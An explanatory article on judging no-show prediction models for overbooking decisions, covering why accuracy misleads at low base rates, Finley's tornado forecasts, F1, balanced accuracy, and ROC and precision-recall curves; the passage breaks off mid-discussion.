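# Why accuracy misleads when predicting no-shows, and which measures suit an overbooking decision

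## What does an overbooking decision need from a prediction?

Airlines, hotels and outpatient clinics overbook, which means they accept more bookings than they can serve because they expect some people not to come. *From No-Show Prediction to Operational Action* (Burlea, Buzea and colleagues, 2026) defines a no-show as someone who neither attends nor cancels early enough for the clinic to reassign the time. A no-show usually leaves the appointment slot empty (Harrop, 2026, *About 1 in 3 medical groups see higher no-shows in 2026*).

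Many providers now use statistical models, trained on past bookings, to estimate which patients will miss their appointments. The most familiar way to judge such a model is accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct. But because most patients attend, a model can be right most of the time by predicting that everyone will come. That prediction doesn't help a clinic decide whether to book a twenty-first patient into a session with twenty slots. The information the clinic needs depends on which decision it is making and on the consequences of its mistakes.

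### Why providers overbook, and how it goes wrong

An empty slot wastes staff time that the clinic has already paid for and makes other patients wait longer. Estimates of the financial loss are old and rough. *Patient No-Show Prediction* (Carreras-García, Delgado-Gómez et al., 2020), a review of 50 studies, cites one clinic where no-shows and cancellations took up 32.2% of scheduled time, with losses of 3 to 14% of annual income. *The Impact of Probabilistic Classifiers on Appointment Scheduling with No-Shows* (Samorani and Harris, 2019) quotes a cost of $564 million for the US Veterans Health Administration in fiscal year 2008, when 18% of its appointments ended as no-shows. Booking extra patients recovers some of that loss. *Health care overbooking cost minimization model* describes overbooking in clinics as an application of the travel industry's methods, and adds that a badly chosen level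 of overbooking leads to longer queues and waits.

In an example from Samorani and Harris, a session has four slots and six patients, with slots 2 and 3 double-booked (two patients each). The provider sees one patient per slot. One of the slot-2 patients stays away, so slot 2 runs normally. Both slot-3 patients arrive, so one has to wait for slot 4, which pushes the slot-4 patient past the end of the session. Two patients each wait one slot, and the provider works one slot of overtime. If one of the slot-3 patients had also stayed away, nobody would have waited. If all six patients had come, the waiting would have totaled six slots and the overtime two. The sixth arrival would thus add four slots of waiting, compared with two for the fifth, because the delay passes to everyone later in the session.

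An airline cannot give an extra passenger a later slot on the same aircraft, so it has to turn someone away. GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, calls a flight with more passengers than the airline can accommodate an "oversale", and calls turning a passenger away "denied boarding". According to the US Department of Transportation's *Bumping & Oversales*, federal rules entitle a domestic passenger who loses a seat involuntarily to twice the one-way fare if they arrive one to two hours late, and four times the fare if they arrive more than two hours late. Airlines may cap these payments at $1,075 and $2,150 respectively.

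Data from a real clinic provide weak evidence of this trade-off. *Using overbooking to manage no-shows in an Italian healthcare center* compares 112 days with overbooking and 62 days without. On the overbooked days, revenue per hour was 15.4% higher and idle time was about 9 minutes shorter, while patients waited about 6 minutes longer and staff worked 10 minutes more overtime. All of these differences were in the expected direction, but only the revenue difference was statistically significant, so the true effects on waiting and overtime could be larger or smaller than these averages.

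It helps to reduce all this to two amounts, the gain G from filling a place that would otherwise have been empty and the loss L when one person too many turns up. An airline can find part of L in the government's compensation table and roughly estimate G from its fares. A clinic has no such table, so it has to set its own values for a patient's half-hour in the waiting room and a nurse's late finish, and two managers could reasonably choose different ones. A single figure for L is also a simplification, since the second surplus patient may cause a larger loss than the first, as in the four-slot session.

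### How often people fail to come

The base rate is the share of all bookings that end as no-shows. In *Prediction without intervention*, Flagel (2026) puts the worldwide average over four decades of studies at about 23%, ranging from 13% in Oceania to 43% in Africa. Flagel also reports that the rates in prediction research are mostly between 10 and 20%. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* gives a similar range, 12 to 23%, from earlier studies of outpatients.

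Rates at individual providers vary around those figures. *From prediction to practice* reports a rate of 16.6% among 38,141 MRI appointments at a university hospital. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports 18.8% at the Mount Sinai hospitals and clinics in New York on days without severe weather. Rates tend to be higher at safety-net providers, which treat patients regardless of their ability to pay. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) reports 23.0% at 12 community clinics in north Texas, and *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show* (Blalock, Corona and colleagues, 2026) reports 32.1% for endoscopies at a single hospital. Harrop describes an August 2026 poll of US medical groups in which more said their rate had risen since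 the year before (32%) than said it had fallen (10%).

Some of the spread in no-show rates comes from how people count them. NHS England's *Hospital Outpatient Activity 2025-26* (2026) gives 8.2 million missed appointments out of 150.3 million, or 5.4%, but that total includes cancelled appointments. *Hospital Outpatient Activity 2024-25* reports that patients cancelled 7.1% of all appointments that year and hospitals another 9.2%. Counting only the appointments that patients either attended or missed raises the English rate for 2025-26 to about 6.6%, which is still low. Blalock and colleagues left out every booking that the patient had cancelled at least two days ahead, which raises the rate. Anyone comparing two clinics, or two models from different clinics, should first check which appointments are in the denominator.

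With a base rate of 10 to 25%, no-shows are uncommon but not very rare. At 15%, a clinic with 10,000 bookings a year has 1,500 absences for a model to learn from, whereas a rate of one in 10,000 would leave it almost nothing. At the same 15% rate, if patients miss appointments independently of one another, everybody turns up in only about one in 26 sessions of 20 patients.

### From a probability to a yes or no

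A no-show model produces a probability for each booking. One of the most widely used models comes from Epic, a maker of electronic health record software, and Agovi and colleagues report that more than 142 organisations use it. Blalock and colleagues say it uses the patient's characteristics, the details of the appointment and the patient's past visits. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) describes a much simpler method. A provider, St. Thomas, had the first idea of dividing each patient's missed visits by the number scheduled and e-mailing the rates every day to clinicians, who would choose which slots to overbook. The weakness of this method is that a patient with one previous appointment can only score 0% or 100%. A trained model can also draw on what similar patients did.

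To act on a predicted probability, a clinic usually has to turn it into a yes or no by choosing a threshold, the probability above which it treats a booking as a likely no-show. With the same model, a patient with a predicted risk of 22% counts as a likely no-show if the threshold is 15% and as a likely attender if it is 30%. Thresholds for reminder calls tend to be low. Flagel lists two randomised trials in which staff telephoned patients with a predicted risk of around 15% or more.

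Suppose a clinic has 20 slots per session and a no-show base rate of 15%. Filling a slot that would have stood empty gains the clinic G = 100, and each patient beyond capacity costs it L = 150, in any currency. Over 1,000 appointments, or 50 full sessions, patients miss 150. If the clinic could foresee every absence and fill every empty slot, it would gain 15,000.

Two models are on offer. Model A flags nobody: it predicts that all 1,000 patients will come. Model B flags 200 appointments as likely no-shows, and patients go on to miss 90 of them. Setting predictions against outcomes gives a table with four cells, here for Model B:

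| | Patient absent | Patient came | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives | 110 false positives | 200 |
| Not flagged | 60 false negatives | 740 true negatives | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

In statistics, "positive" means the outcome that the model is meant to detect, which here is absence. A false positive is a person predicted to be absent who comes, and a false negative is a person predicted to come who is absent. Model A never predicts an absence, so the top row of its table is empty and the bottom row has 150 false negatives and 850 true negatives. It still makes more correct predictions than Model B, 850 compared with 830.

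### Whom to telephone, which slot to double-book, how many extra to book

A clinic can put the same predictions to at least three uses, and a given mistake does not cost the same in each.

Prediction errors do the least harm when the clinic uses the predictions for reminder calls. If it rings everyone whom Model B flags, the 110 false positives each take a few minutes of a receptionist's time, and the 60 false negatives are missed chances to save a slot. Staff time is usually the constraint, so the clinic mainly needs a list with the patients most likely to miss their appointments at the top. Burlea and colleagues tested this use on records from a dental clinic in Riyadh, assuming that staff could handle only 5 to 30% of appointments. At 10%, ranking appointments by probability covered 15.88% of the scheduled minutes that patients later missed. Ranking them by probability multiplied by appointment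 length covered 23.04%, because longer appointments waste more time when missed. The comparison is retrospective, so it doesn't show whether the calls would have worked. Even for reminder calls, when the clinic multiplies each probability by something else, such as appointment length, the ranking depends on the sizes of the probabilities as well as their order.

Double-booking a slot is a decision about one patient. If that patient comes after all, two people have the same appointment and one of them waits. For this reason Huang and Hanauer, whose work Carreras-García and colleagues summarise, treated a false positive as more serious than a false negative and chose their threshold accordingly. Suppose the invented clinic double-booked every slot that Model B flags, and the second patient always came. It would fill 90 empty slots and put two patients in 110 others. Each crowded slot costs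 more than a filled one brings in, so the clinic would lose money by double-booking on these flags, even though they were good enough for reminder calls. To decide which slots to double-book, it needs the actual probability that each patient will miss the appointment, which it can weigh against G and L. A ranking doesn't give that probability. The patient most likely to be absent that day may have only a 35% chance of staying away, which leaves a 65% chance of two patients in one slot.

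The decision about how many extra people to book for a whole session depends on how many patients stay away, not on which ones. Blalock and colleagues suggest adding up the predicted probabilities of everyone on the list and opening an extra slot once the total passes a limit fixed in advance. For 20 patients at 15% each, the total is three expected absences, though the best number of extra bookings also depends on G, L and how much the number of absences varies from session to session. In the total, an estimate that is too high for one patient can offset an estimate that is too low for another.

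Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. In the endoscopy data of Blalock and colleagues, patients with higher Epic scores did miss more appointments, but the scores were too low across almost their whole range. Their fitted line puts the real no-show rate at 29% for patients scored at 10%. Staff who used the scores only to decide whom to ring first would have no reason to notice the error, but a scheduler who added up the scores of ten such patients would expect one absence instead of about three, and would book too few extra patients.

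Adding up patients' predicted probabilities gives a better estimate of absences than counting flags. In an average session of 20 patients, Model B flags four. About two of those four miss their appointments, along with one more whom the model didn't flag. A clinic that counted each flag as an absence would expect four empty places and find about three. Both a patient just above the threshold and one who is almost certain not to come get the same flag, but the expected number of absences depends on the difference between their probabilities.

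## Why can a model that never predicts a no-show win on accuracy?

Model A beats Model B by 850 correct predictions to 830 because most patients attend, and accuracy gives equal weight to correct predictions about attenders and no-shows. Accuracy combines recall, the share of no-shows that a model flags, with specificity, the share of attenders that it leaves unflagged. Model B flags 90 of the 150 no-shows, a recall of 60%, and leaves 740 of the 850 attenders unflagged, a specificity of 87.1%.

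Write TP and TN for the numbers of true positives and true negatives, P for the number of no-shows and N for the number of attenders. Then:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (P + N) = (TP / P) × P / (P + N) + (TN / N) × N / (P + N)

Here TP / P is recall, TN / N is specificity, and P / (P + N) is the base rate, which gives:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × specificity

An appendix to *Predicting Extubation Readiness in Extreme Preterm Infants based on Patterns of Breathing* (2018), a study of when premature babies can come off a ventilator, contains the same derivation. For Model B the formula gives 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.871, or 83%. Model A has a recall of zero and a specificity of one, so its accuracy is simply one minus the base rate, 85%. That is the trivial baseline, the score of a rule that uses no information about the individual. (In a clinic where more than half of patients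 stayed away, the best such rule would be "nobody will come", and it would score the base rate.)

Accuracy is a weighted average of recall (the share of no-shows a model catches) and specificity (the share of people who show up that it predicts correctly). When 15% of people are no-shows, specificity gets 85% of the weight. Compared with a model that never predicts a no-show, Model B gains nine points of accuracy because its recall rises from zero to 60%, but loses eleven because its specificity falls from 100% to 87.1%.

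### What it takes to beat "everyone will come"

Start with the rule that flags nobody, and add a model's flags one at a time. Each flag changes one prediction from "will come" to "will not come". If the patient stays away, a wrong prediction becomes a right one. If the patient comes, a right prediction becomes a wrong one. After all the flags, the number of correct predictions has therefore changed by the true positives minus the false positives (FP):

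accuracy − (1 − base rate) = (TP − FP) / number of bookings

A model is more accurate than the trivial baseline only if it has more true positives (TP) than false positives (FP). This means its precision, the share of flagged bookings that are no-shows, TP / (TP + FP), must be above 50%. Model B has 90 true positives and 110 false positives, so its precision is 45%. It makes 20 fewer correct predictions than Model A, and its accuracy is two percentage points lower.

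The requirement is the same at every base rate, but it is harder to meet where no-shows are less common. At a base rate of 15%, the patients a model flags must be more than 3.3 times as likely as the average patient to miss their appointments, compared with 1.7 times at a base rate of 30%.

*Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) gives worked examples of two classifiers that both have an accuracy of 0.90. One finds half of the positive cases, and half of its flags are correct. The other flags nothing. They tie because the first classifier's correct flags raise its accuracy exactly as much as its incorrect flags lower it.

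The same arithmetic affects how analysts build models as well as how they judge them. According to *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011), accuracy favours the majority class so heavily that using it sometimes produces classifiers that never predict the minority class. A clinic that asks for the most accurate model may therefore get a more complicated one that, like Model A, never predicts a no-show.

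### Equal costs and a 50% threshold

Accuracy counts all errors equally, which assumes that a false positive and a false negative do the same harm. *An empirical evaluation of imbalanced data strategies* (2018) calls this the main problem with accuracy. Switching from Model A to Model B removes 90 missed no-shows and adds 110 false flags, so B is better whenever a missed no-show does more than about 1.22 times as much harm as a false flag. That ratio is plausible for reminder calls. For double-booking with G = 100 and L = 150, A is better. Accuracy also ranks A higher, but it would do so whatever G and L were.

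Accuracy also favours a threshold of 50%. If a patient has probability p of not showing up, flagging them as a no-show is right with probability p, and leaving them unflagged is right with probability 1 − p. Flagging therefore gives the better chance of a correct prediction only when p is above 50%. This threshold is the same for every clinic because accuracy treats a wrong flag and a missed no-show as equally bad. If one error is worse than the other, the best threshold changes.

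A model's predicted probabilities can match the actual no-show rates without any of them reaching 50%. Suppose Model B gives the 200 appointments it flags a 45% chance of a no-show and the other 800 a 7.5% chance. Patients miss 90 of the 200 and 60 of the 800, so both probabilities are correct and the model is what statisticians call perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 50%, it flags nobody, so its four-cell table is identical to Model A's and its accuracy is 85%. Lowering the threshold to anywhere between 7.5% and 45% makes it flag the 200 appointments again, and its accuracy drops to 83%.

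A scheduler could still use the probabilities. Patients in the high-risk group are six times as likely to miss their appointments as the rest. A session of 20 high-risk patients would have nine absences on average, and a session of 20 low-risk patients would have 1.5. Accuracy at the 50% threshold is the same whether or not the model distinguishes between these two sessions.

Even a good model can therefore fail to beat the baseline of predicting that everyone will come. If the clinic's records don't identify any group of patients in which more than half miss their appointments, no model built on those records can be more accurate than that baseline, however well it separates patients with a 45% risk from those with a 7.5% risk.

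### Finley's tornado forecasts

Weather forecasters had this argument in 1884. John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, had spent March, April and May of that year forecasting, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. He published the results in July. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools them into a single table:

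| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. If he had forecast "no tornado" every time, he would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. The formula for flags gives the same gap, since 28 true positives minus 72 false positives is −44, and 44 is 1.6% of 2,803.

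A month after Finley's article, the journal *Science* printed a letter signed only "G", objecting that "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95% (quoted in Beh 2024, *Looking Into the i of the Storm*). Beh suspects that the writer was Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, though nobody has confirmed it. Gilbert did make the same point under his own name in September. He wrote that the fallacy lay in counting predictions of a rare event together with predictions of a frequent one "without any system of weighting" (transcribed in Halbert 2021, *Library Series*). He still said that the forecasts showed encouraging progress.

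Gilbert proposed two replacements. His "ratio of verification" leaves out the 2,680 easy cases in which nobody forecast a tornado and none came. It divides the number of correct tornado forecasts by the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast or occurred: 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. Gilbert saw that this still rewards luck, because some random forecasts would be right. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, so 100 random tornado forecasts would score 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8 hits. Subtracting 1.8 from the top and bottom of the fraction gives his "ratio of success", 0.216.

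Later the same year, the logician Charles Sanders Peirce proposed another measure in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He imagined that an infallible witness made a share i of the forecasts, and that an ignorant witness made the rest, saying "tornado" with a fixed frequency j whatever the weather. Together they would forecast a share i + (1 − i) × j of the real tornadoes, and would wrongly forecast a tornado in a share (1 − i) × j of the quiet periods. Subtracting the second share from the first leaves i. For Finley, i is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523, so his results were as good as if an infallible witness had made just over half of the forecasts. In the terms used for no-show models, Peirce's measure is recall plus specificity minus one.

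Any forecast that never says "tornado" scores zero on all three measures. Applied to the two no-show models, they also reverse the order that accuracy gives:

| | Accuracy | Gilbert's ratio of verification | Gilbert's ratio of success | Peirce's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's forecasts | 96.6% | 0.228 | 0.216 | 0.523 |
| "No tornado" every time | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 83.0% | 0.346 | 0.261 | 0.471 |
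| Model A | 85.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gilbert's measure ranks Model B above Finley, while Peirce's ranks Finley above Model B. Peirce's divides Finley's 72 false alarms by 2,752 quiet periods, so they barely lower his score. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, notes that for rare events the measure comes close to recall alone. Each hit adds 1/51 to Finley's score and each false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so one hit makes up for 54 false alarms. For a clinic with a 15% base rate, one correctly flagged no-show makes up for 5.7 false flags. Accuracy fixes this ratio at one to one and Peirce's measure sets it by how common the event is, but neither takes account of what an empty slot or a crowded one costs the clinic.

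The same goes for balanced accuracy, a popular modern alternative to accuracy. It is the average of recall and specificity, 73.5% for Model B and 50% for Model A, and doubling it and subtracting one gives Peirce's measure. Researchers sometimes get the same effect by testing a classifier on data with equal numbers of positive and negative cases and reporting ordinary accuracy, a practice that *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) describes. Balanced accuracy exposes a model that flags nobody, but when a model does flag patients, it can't show whether a clinic should double-book their appointments.

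Some of Finley's contemporaries doubted that any single score was enough. The mathematician Myrick Doolittle, who had proposed a measure himself, wrote in 1888 that Finley had provided a "much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations". He thought that averaging the success rates of two different kinds of prediction produced nothing of value, and the formula at the start of this section is such an average. Others considered the consequences of forecasts. Peirce's paper included a formula for the average profit per forecast, and in 1890 a writer named Nichols argued that a warning is justified at a lower probability when the benefit of a correct one is larger relative to the harm of a false one. By that standard Finley's forecasts had some value, since a tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and fewer than 1% of his others.

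Later researchers reinvented these measures, apparently without knowing the originals. According to Murphy, Gilbert's first ratio reappeared as the threat score in 1949 and as the critical success index in 1975. Beh points out that Peirce's measure is identical to the index Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950.

### How published no-show models do against the baseline

Carreras-García and colleagues reviewed 50 no-show prediction studies and found 15 that gave both an accuracy and a no-show rate. Their discussion says accuracy was higher than the attendance rate in five of the 15, but their abstract says this was true of only two. The review doesn't explain the difference, which may come from the studies whose figures it printed. It prints both numbers for eleven studies, and accuracy was higher than the attendance rate in two of them. The discussion also cites ten studies where accuracy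 was not higher, which fits a total of five in 15. The other three would then be among the studies whose accuracy the review counted but did not print. By either count, at least two thirds of the models were no more accurate than predicting that everyone will attend, which requires no data.

The nine reported accuracies that fell below the attendance rate did so by 2.7 to 15.8 percentage points. The largest gap was in a 2014 study by Ma and colleagues, whose model was 65% accurate when 80.8% of patients attended. By the formula for flags, that model had about 16 more false positives than true positives for every 100 bookings. Most of the accuracies were measured on a held-out part of the data, while the no-show rates come from the full dataset. That difference could explain a small shortfall, but it could hardly explain one of 16 points.

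Neither of the two reported successes is strong evidence. One is a 1995 neural network with an accuracy of 91.11%, where about 80% of patients attended. The researchers had complete data on 190 patients, kept a quarter of them for testing, and got no prediction for 5% of the data. Getting 41 predictions right out of 45 would give 91.11%, which would put the network only about five patients ahead of always predicting attendance. The other is a 2019 decision tree with an accuracy of 89.6% on 100,000 appointments, against a baseline of 80%. According to the review's summary, the researchers tested it on the same data they had used to build it, which tends to inflate the score. Thirteen of the 50 studies did this.

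Many models are less accurate than Model A, which predicts that everyone will attend and so has an accuracy equal to the attendance rate. Carreras-García and colleagues suggest that the shortage of no-shows in the data pushes algorithms towards the same prediction. That can explain why a model would match Model A's accuracy, but not why it would score lower. One study in the review comes very close to matching it. At some thresholds, the 2017 models of Devasahay and colleagues caught 4% of no-shows and had a specificity of 99%. With a no-show rate of 18.6%, their accuracy works out at 81.3%, which is 0.1 percentage points below the attendance rate.

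A model's accuracy falls below the attendance rate when fewer than half of the patients it flags stay away. This can happen because the model is poor or because its threshold is below 50%, which is often the sensible choice. Huang and Hanauer, who chose their threshold with the harm from false positives in mind, reported shorter waits even though their accuracy was 86.1% and 88.8% of patients attended. Lotfi and Torres had an accuracy of 78% where 84% of patients attended. They put their predicted probabilities into a scheduling system and reported that use of the clinic's capacity rose from 46% to 72.9%. The review does not separate the effect of the predictions from that of the new scheduling method, so this result is only suggestive. Carreras-García and colleagues read the low accuracies as a sign of how hard no-shows are to predict, but the accuracies alone can't establish that.

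Researchers elsewhere have made the same mistake. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) cites a survey of research on data with a rare class, which found that 201 papers, 38% of the total, used accuracy. It also reports that several published methods were less accurate than always predicting the majority class would have been.

### Accuracies from different clinics

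A more recent review by Toffaha and colleagues (2025), *Predicting patient no-shows using machine learning*, covers 52 publications from 2010 to 2025 and reports accuracies from 52% to 99.44%. Flagel doesn't find the top of that range believable for something that depends on human behaviour. An accuracy of 99.44% means fewer than six errors in 1,000 bookings. A model could achieve that by flagging nobody if the no-show rate were half a percent, but at a rate of 15% it would have to identify nearly every no-show. A model can also reach such a figure by mistake if it learns from information that arrived after the outcome. Flagel warns, in connection with clinical risk models, that the results then look excellent in retrospect but are useless in practice.

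The lowest accuracy in the range, 52%, is no easier to interpret. In a clinic where 15% of patients miss their appointments, a model with that accuracy is 33 percentage points less accurate than a baseline that predicts everyone will come. In a clinic where half of patients miss them, it is slightly more accurate than the baseline. Some studies don't report the no-show rate, so readers can't tell whether the model beat the baseline. For example, Carreras-García and colleagues found that Dashtban and Li reported an accuracy of 69% for a neural network trained on 1.6 million appointments but didn't give the no-show rate.

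*Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020) notes that an accuracy of 80% may be good when two outcomes are equally common, but is no better than guesswork when one outcome makes up 80% or more of the data. The accuracy of a model that never predicts a no-show therefore depends on the no-show rate, which ranges from 3 to 80% according to a literature review in *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging*. Such a model would be about 93% accurate for English hospital outpatients and about 68% accurate for the endoscopy bookings that Blalock and colleagues studied.

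Suppose that four clinics adopt Model B, and that in each of them it flags 60% of no-shows and leaves 87.1% of attenders unflagged, as before. Only the base rate differs:

| Base rate | Accuracy of Model B | Trivial baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.4% | 90% | −5.6 points |
| 15% | 83.0% | 85% | −2.0 points |
| 20% | 81.6% | 80% | +1.6 points |
| 25% | 80.3% | 75% | +5.3 points |

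Model B's accuracy is highest in the clinic where it falls furthest below the baseline that never predicts a no-show, and lowest in the clinic where it exceeds that baseline by the most. Model B is more accurate than the baseline only when the no-show rate is above about 17.7%. In practice, recall and specificity would also vary between clinics because their patients differ, so differences in accuracy would reflect those changes as well as the no-show rate.

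The same thing can happen within one clinic over time. If better reminders cut the no-show rate from 20% to 10%, and Model B kept flagging the same shares of absentees and attenders, its accuracy would rise from 81.6% to 84.4%. A manager watching only accuracy would think the model had improved, even though the share of its flags that were correct would have fallen from more than half to less than half.

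## Do precision, recall and ranking curves do better?

Precision and recall both leave out the 740 attenders whom Model B correctly left unflagged, so many easy correct predictions cannot raise either measure. Precision is undefined for Model A, which flags nobody. Model B's precision of 45% means that staff making reminder calls would ring about 2.2 flagged patients for each one who was going to stay away, and its recall of 60% means that they would never ring 40% of the no-shows.

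Precision or recall is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. Flagging all 1,000 patients gives 100% recall but 15% precision, while flagging a single patient who then stays away gives 100% precision but 0.7% recall. A clinic comparing two models therefore needs both figures, and may find that one model has better precision and the other better recall.

### F1 and balanced accuracy

Researchers often break such ties with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With FN for the number of false negatives:

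F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is a rescaled version of the "ratio of verification" that Gilbert proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts. For Model B, Gilbert's ratio is 180 / (180 + 110 + 60), or 0.51. If R is Gilbert's ratio, F1 equals 2R / (1 + R), so the two measures always rank models in the same order.

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives. If the clinic added 5,000 appointments that every patient kept, and Model B flagged none of them, its F1 would still be 0.51. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) accept that true negatives may be irrelevant in some fields outside medicine, but argue that they generally matter within it. They also point out that F1 changes if the analyst treats attendance as the positive outcome. This switch has a large effect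 on the two models' scores. The table below also includes a rule that flags everyone, and the last column shows what the clinic would gain or lose by double-booking every flagged slot, with G = 100, L = 150 and a second patient who always comes.

| | F1, absence as positive | F1, attendance as positive | Result of double-booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (flags nobody) | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.51 | 0.90 | −7,500 |
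| Flag everyone | 0.26 | 0 | −112,500 |

Model A leads on F1, as it did on accuracy, when attendance is the positive outcome. When absence is the positive outcome, flagging everyone gives a higher F1 than flagging nobody, although it would be by far the most expensive way to double-book. Anyone reading an F1 in a no-show study should check which outcome the researchers counted as positive.

F1 also builds in a trade-off between the two kinds of error. The bottom of the fraction, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of flags plus the number of no-shows. One more flag adds 1 to the bottom, and adds 2 to the top if the patient stays away. If the patient's probability of staying away is p, the extra flag raises F1 on average when 2p is larger than the current F1, or p is more than half of it. That threshold is about 26% for Model B and would be 40% for a model with an F1 of 0.80. It depends on the model's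 F1, not on the clinic's G and L. Variants called F2 and F0.5 shift the balance towards recall and precision respectively, but they don't take G and L into account either.

Van Calster and colleagues checked 32 performance measures against two criteria. The first is whether a model with the correct probabilities would get the best expected score. The second is whether the measure either assesses only statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both.

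Balanced accuracy, 73.5% for Model B, counts true negatives through specificity, but the base rate determines how it weighs missed no-shows against false alarms. Flagging one more patient raises balanced accuracy, on average, whenever that patient's no-show probability is above the base rate. At a clinic with a 15% no-show rate, expected balanced accuracy is therefore highest when everyone above 15% is flagged. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, a study of a joint-replacement clinic in Los Angeles, reports results at the threshold that maximises recall plus specificity, and therefore balanced accuracy. Its best model had a recall of 76% and a specificity of 72% at that threshold. With a base rate of 6.9%, that means flagging about 31% of patients, while the researchers considered 20% a realistic number for the clinic to contact.

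### The same model at another clinic

Precision changes with the base rate even when the model does not. The false positive rate is the share of attenders that a model flags, or one minus specificity. Then:

precision = base rate × recall / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Take the four clinics that adopted Model B with the same recall (60%) and false positive rate (12.9%):

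| Base rate | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.0% | 0.43 | 73.5% |
| 15% | 45.0% | 0.51 | 73.5% |
| 20% | 53.7% | 0.57 | 73.5% |
| 25% | 60.7% | 0.60 | 73.5% |

Staff at the first clinic would make 2.9 calls for each no-show they reached, and staff at the last would make 1.6. Precision is therefore the right measure for planning calls at one clinic, but a poor one for comparing models from different clinics. A manager who saw only the first two columns might think the last clinic had bought a better model.

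### Two curves from one ranked list

Every measure so far depends on a threshold. To judge a model before choosing a threshold, analysts rank patients by predicted probability and lower the threshold one patient at a time. In this invented session of ten patients, three miss their appointments. The last three columns show what happens if the clinic flags the patient in that row and everyone ranked higher.

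| Rank | Predicted probability | Outcome | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Absent | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | Came | 33% | 14% | 50% |
| 3 | 45% | Absent | 67% | 14% | 67% |
| 4 | 35% | Came | 67% | 29% | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | Came | 67% | 43% | 40% |
| 6 | 25% | Absent | 100% | 43% | 50% |
| 7 | 20% | Came | 100% | 57% | 43% |
| 8 | 15% | Came | 100% | 71% | 38% |
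| 9 | 12% | Came | 100% | 86% | 33% |
| 10 | 8% | Came | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection) plots recall vertically against the false positive rate horizontally. It starts in the bottom left corner, where no one is flagged. Going down the list, each no-show moves the curve up by a third and each attender moves it right by a seventh, until it reaches the top right corner. A perfect list would have all three no-shows at the top, so the curve would go straight up before it went right.

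The area under this curve is the AUC. Each attender contributes a strip one-seventh wide, and the height of the strip is the share of no-shows who rank above that attender. The second patient on the list ranks below one of the three no-shows, the fourth and fifth rank below two, and the last four rank below all three. The area is therefore (1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 7 = 0.81. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because the no-show has the higher probability in 17 of the 21 possible pairs of a no-show and an attender, and 17/21 = 0.81. The AUC is thus the chance that a randomly chosen no-show ranks above a randomly chosen attender.

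A random order would get half of those pairs right, however many no-shows there were, so the baseline AUC is 0.5. Tied pairs count as half, so Model A, which gives every patient the same prediction, also scores 0.5. If Model B only sorts patients into a flagged and an unflagged group, its AUC is 0.735, the same as its balanced accuracy.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. On the ten-patient list, precision starts at 100%, falls with each attender, rises with each later no-show, and ends at the base rate of 30% when all ten patients are flagged. The usual summary is average precision, which approximates the area under the curve. It is the mean of the precision values at the ranks where a no-show appears: (1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72. In a long list in random order, about 30% of the patients above any threshold would be no-shows, so the baseline for this area is the base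 rate.

Because this baseline varies with the no-show rate, published figures are easy to misread. Burlea and colleagues report an average precision of 0.61 for their dental model, and the best arthroplasty models had a precision-recall area of 0.28. But patients missed 43.8% of the appointments in the dental test data and only 6.9% of those at the arthroplasty clinic, so the dental figure is 1.4 times its baseline and the arthroplasty figure is about four times its baseline. The best arthroplasty model also had a higher AUC than the dental model, 0.81 compared with 0.69.

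### Which area suits an uncommon outcome?

Many researchers believe that the precision-recall area is the better measure when the positive outcome is uncommon. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) made the best-known case for precision-recall curves. It simulated classifiers of different quality on 1,000 positive cases, first with 1,000 negatives and then with 10,000. The ROC curves were identical in both settings, although precision was lower with more negatives. At one point on one of the curves, the classifier produced 500 true positives and 160 false positives in the balanced data, a precision of 76%. At the same point in the imbalanced data, it produced 500 true positives and 1,600 false positives, a precision of 24%.

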